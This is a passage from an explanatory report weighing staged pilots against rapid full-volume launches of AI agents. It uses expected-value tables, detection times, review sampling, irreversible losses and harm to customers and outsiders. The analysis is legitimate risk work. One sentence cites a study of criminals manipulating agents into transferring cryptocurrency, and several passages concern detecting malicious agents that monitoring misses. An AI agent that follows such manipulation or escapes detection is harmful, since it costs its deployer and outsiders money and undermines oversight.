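With rapid deployment, a good agent runs for 12 months and earns $540,000. A bad agent runs for d months until the company detects the problem and switches it off for the rest of the year. The expected value is:

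0.8 × $540,000 − 0.2 × $50,000 × d = $432,000 − $10,000d

With staged deployment, the company runs a one-month pilot on a tenth of the tasks. An employee reviews each pilot task for $2 and catches half of the errors before they take effect. The company then moves the agent to full use if it is good and drops it if it is bad.

| | Good agent | Bad agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of 1,000 pilot tasks | $5,000 | $5,000 |
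| Cost of reviews | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Expected errors that get through | 0.5, costing $250 | 10, costing $5,000 |
| Result of the pilot | $2,750 | −$2,000 |
| Following 11 months | $495,000 | $0 |
| Total | $497,750 | −$2,000 |

The expected value of staged deployment is 0.8 × $497,750 − 0.2 × $2,000 = $397,800. Rapid deployment is better when $432,000 − $10,000d is greater than $397,800, or when d is less than 3.42. The company should launch at full volume if it would detect a bad agent within about 3.4 months.

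Delay accounts for almost all of the cost of staging. A good agent earns $42,250 less in the pilot month than it would at full volume, while the reviews cost $2,000. Given the 80:20 odds, the average error rate is 0.48%, so each $2 review prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.48% × $500 = $1.20, which is too little to justify it under the break-even rule for human approval. The reviews are worthwhile here only because they help show which kind of agent the company has.

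Now suppose that a bad agent could also do something the company can't undo, such as sending every customer's passport details to a stranger. At full volume, a bad agent has a 1% chance each month of causing a $3 million loss, which adds an expected $30,000 a month. Its total expected loss rises from $50,000 to $80,000 a month, and the value of rapid deployment becomes:

$432,000 − 0.2 × $80,000 × d = $432,000 − $16,000d

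The pilot handles a tenth of the volume, so it carries a tenth of the risk, or $3,000. Multiplying this by the 20% chance that the agent is bad reduces the value of staging by $600, to $397,200. The break-even detection time is now $34,800 ÷ $16,000, or about 2.2 months.

Averages can hide how much this risk matters to a particular company. If detection takes two months, rapid deployment is worth $400,000, and its expected profit is still slightly higher than the pilot's. But it carries about a one in 250 chance of losing $3 million, compared with one in 5,000 in the pilot. A company with $1 million in the bank could reasonably give up $2,800 in expected profit to reduce that risk.

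### Changing the assumptions

Each row below makes one change to the original example, without the $3 million loss unless stated.

| Change | Rapid deployment | Staged deployment | Rapid wins if detection takes less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $432,000 − $10,000d | $397,800 | 3.4 months |
| Possible $3 million loss | $432,000 − $16,000d | $397,200 | 2.2 months |
| 5% chance of a bad agent | $513,000 − $2,500d | $472,763 | Wins all year |
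| 50% chance of a bad agent | $270,000 − $25,000d | $247,875 | 0.9 months |
| Errors cost $1,000 | $384,000 − $30,000d | $352,600 | 1.0 month |
| Pilot covers half of the tasks | $432,000 − $10,000d | $405,000 | 2.7 months |
| Pilot lasts three months | $432,000 − $10,000d | $329,400 | 10.3 months |

Whether staging is worthwhile depends heavily on the chance that the agent is bad. If better offline tests reduced that chance from 20% to 5%, the company would do better to launch at once, even if it then took all year to notice a bad agent. A company that has hardly tested its agent should be much more cautious. The value of staging also depends on the pilot's design. It falls by $68,400 if the agent stays in a small pilot for two more months, but a pilot that covers half of the tasks reduces the cost of delay.

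The cost of an error can be enough to decide between staged and rapid deployment. For a shop selling $60 kettles, even 200 wrong refunds a month would cost only $12,000, so an agent that saved $50,000 worth of labour would still be profitable. The shop would want to fix the errors, but would have little financial reason to delay the launch. That would change if fraudsters discovered the weakness and pushed the error rate above 2%.

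The example also assumes that the pilot always identifies a bad agent. Suppose the company expands the agent's use if reviewers catch no more than three errors in the 1,000 pilot tasks. If they catch half of the errors, a bad agent has about a 1% chance of passing, and a good one fails only about 0.2% of the time. But if they catch 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's paid testers, a bad agent passes 71% of the time. The company then learns very little from delaying deployment by a month, and staging beats rapid deployment only if a bad agent would otherwise run undetected for more than about 11 months.

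### When a fast launch is the better choice

A company can collect the same evidence at full volume. Suppose it launches fully and has an employee review a random 1,000 of the first month's 10,000 bookings, after the agent has made them. This costs the same $2,000 and provides as much evidence about the error rate as the pilot, while the other 9,000 tasks also earn money. If the company switches off a bad agent at the end of the month, the expected value is:

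$432,000 − $10,000 − $2,000 = $420,000

That is $22,200 more than the staged deployment. A slow deployment with weak monitoring has less than half the expected value, even though its pilot is six times as long. The company runs a six-month pilot on a tenth of the tasks, but its reviewers approve everything, so it never notices a bad agent and expands whichever one it has. A good agent earns $285,000 over the year and a bad one loses $342,000, for an expected value of $159,600.

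Being able to undo mistakes helps the case for rapid deployment as much as monitoring does. If the company can correct wrong bookings quickly enough to reduce the cost of each from $500 to $300, a bad agent loses only $10,000 a month, and rapid deployment is still the better choice even if the problem goes unnoticed all year. An undo procedure may therefore be a better use of money than another month of testing.

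The argument fails if a single mistake could be expensive enough. With a possible loss of $3 million, the closely monitored launch is worth $414,000 and is still the better choice. If the possible loss were $30 million, the launch would be worth $360,000 and the pilot $391,800. Sampling can't prevent such a loss, so the company would first have to remove the agent's access to the passport details, or keep the agent's volume low until the company knew more.

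Many companies also overestimate their monitoring. In Dataiku's poll, 68% of British respondents said it would take more than 24 hours to detect a malicious agent, and only 49% could produce an audit trail of what an agent had done, according to The News International. A day or two would be quick enough in the travel example. But an agent that gets one booking in 50 wrong could take longer to detect than a malicious one, which may do something conspicuous, because occasional errors are hard to notice until somebody counts them. ISACA (2026), a professional body, polled more than 3,400 specialists in fields such as IT audit and security and also found uncertainty about who would respond to an AI security incident. A company should plant errors to measure its detection time before using that time to justify a full launch.

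### Delay and competition

Some staged deployments never end. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that many agents stay in the experimental phase because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't fully describe or guarantee. The usual solution is to restrict the agent's actions until a traditional assessment can cover them, which works for narrow procedures but excludes more flexible work. In the travel example, if the company dropped a bad agent after a month but kept a good one in the pilot all year, the project would be worth only $26,000, more than $370,000 less than if the pilot had ended on time.

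Delay costs the company more than a month's savings if a rival launches first and some customers leave for good. Suppose waiting a month would cost it $20,000 in lost customers if its agent is good. That adds 0.8 × $20,000 to the cost of staging, and the break-even detection time rises from 3.4 to 5.0 months. But a bad launch can also drive customers away, so the estimate has to include both losses.

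Investors may reward fast deployment before anyone knows whether it worked. The Star reports that Klarna's announcement about the work of 700 employees made shares in the call centre company Teleperformance fall sharply. A manager at a rival would have struggled to argue for six more months of testing that week. If every company in a market hurries in response, they may all take risks that none would have chosen alone, and gain no lasting lead because the others moved just as fast. A company told to hurry should ask which customers it expects to lose by waiting and how many would come back.

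### Harm to people outside the company

The $500 cost of a wrong booking covers what the travel company pays for new tickets and refunds, but not customers' own losses, such as a missed wedding. If customers lose another $200 per error on average, the total cost is $700. At that cost, rapid deployment is worth $412,800 − $18,000d, where d is the number of months detection takes, and staged deployment is worth $379,720. Rapid deployment is therefore better only if detection takes less than about 1.8 months.

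The company and its customers therefore have conflicting interests when detection takes between 1.8 and 3.4 months. At 2.5 months, launching at full volume would make the company $9,200 more but leave the company and its customers together $11,920 worse off.

Customers also lose when a useful service arrives late. If the agent's faster answers are worth $1 per task to the customer, the break-even detection time in the combined calculation rises from 1.8 to 2.5 months. Klarna's customers apparently got their answers nine minutes sooner, a real benefit across millions of conversations. The stakes are much higher for driverless cars. If they injure fewer people than human drivers do, as Waymo's own comparisons indicate, an unnecessary year of delay means injuries that the cars could have prevented. But an average improvement did not help the pedestrian whom the Cruise car dragged, and she had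 never agreed to take part in its deployment.

Some outsiders who could be harmed have no dealings with the company. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, describes criminals manipulating agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warns of harm that no single deployer would notice, such as many agents editing web pages until what people read online becomes less varied. The study calls such risks mostly theoretical so far. Even if they became common, a company would find it hard to include them in its calculations, because its share of the harm would be tiny.

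For more ordinary harm, a company can repeat the 12-month calculation with customers' and other people's losses included. If rapid deployment comes out ahead only when those losses are excluded, the company can compensate the people affected, which makes the losses its own costs. It can also start with customers who have agreed to use the agent and can easily reach a person. Commonwealth Bank's 45 employees had no such choice, and they spent weeks expecting to lose their jobs because of an assessment the bank later admitted was wrong. A calculation of the bot's savings would probably have left out that harm.
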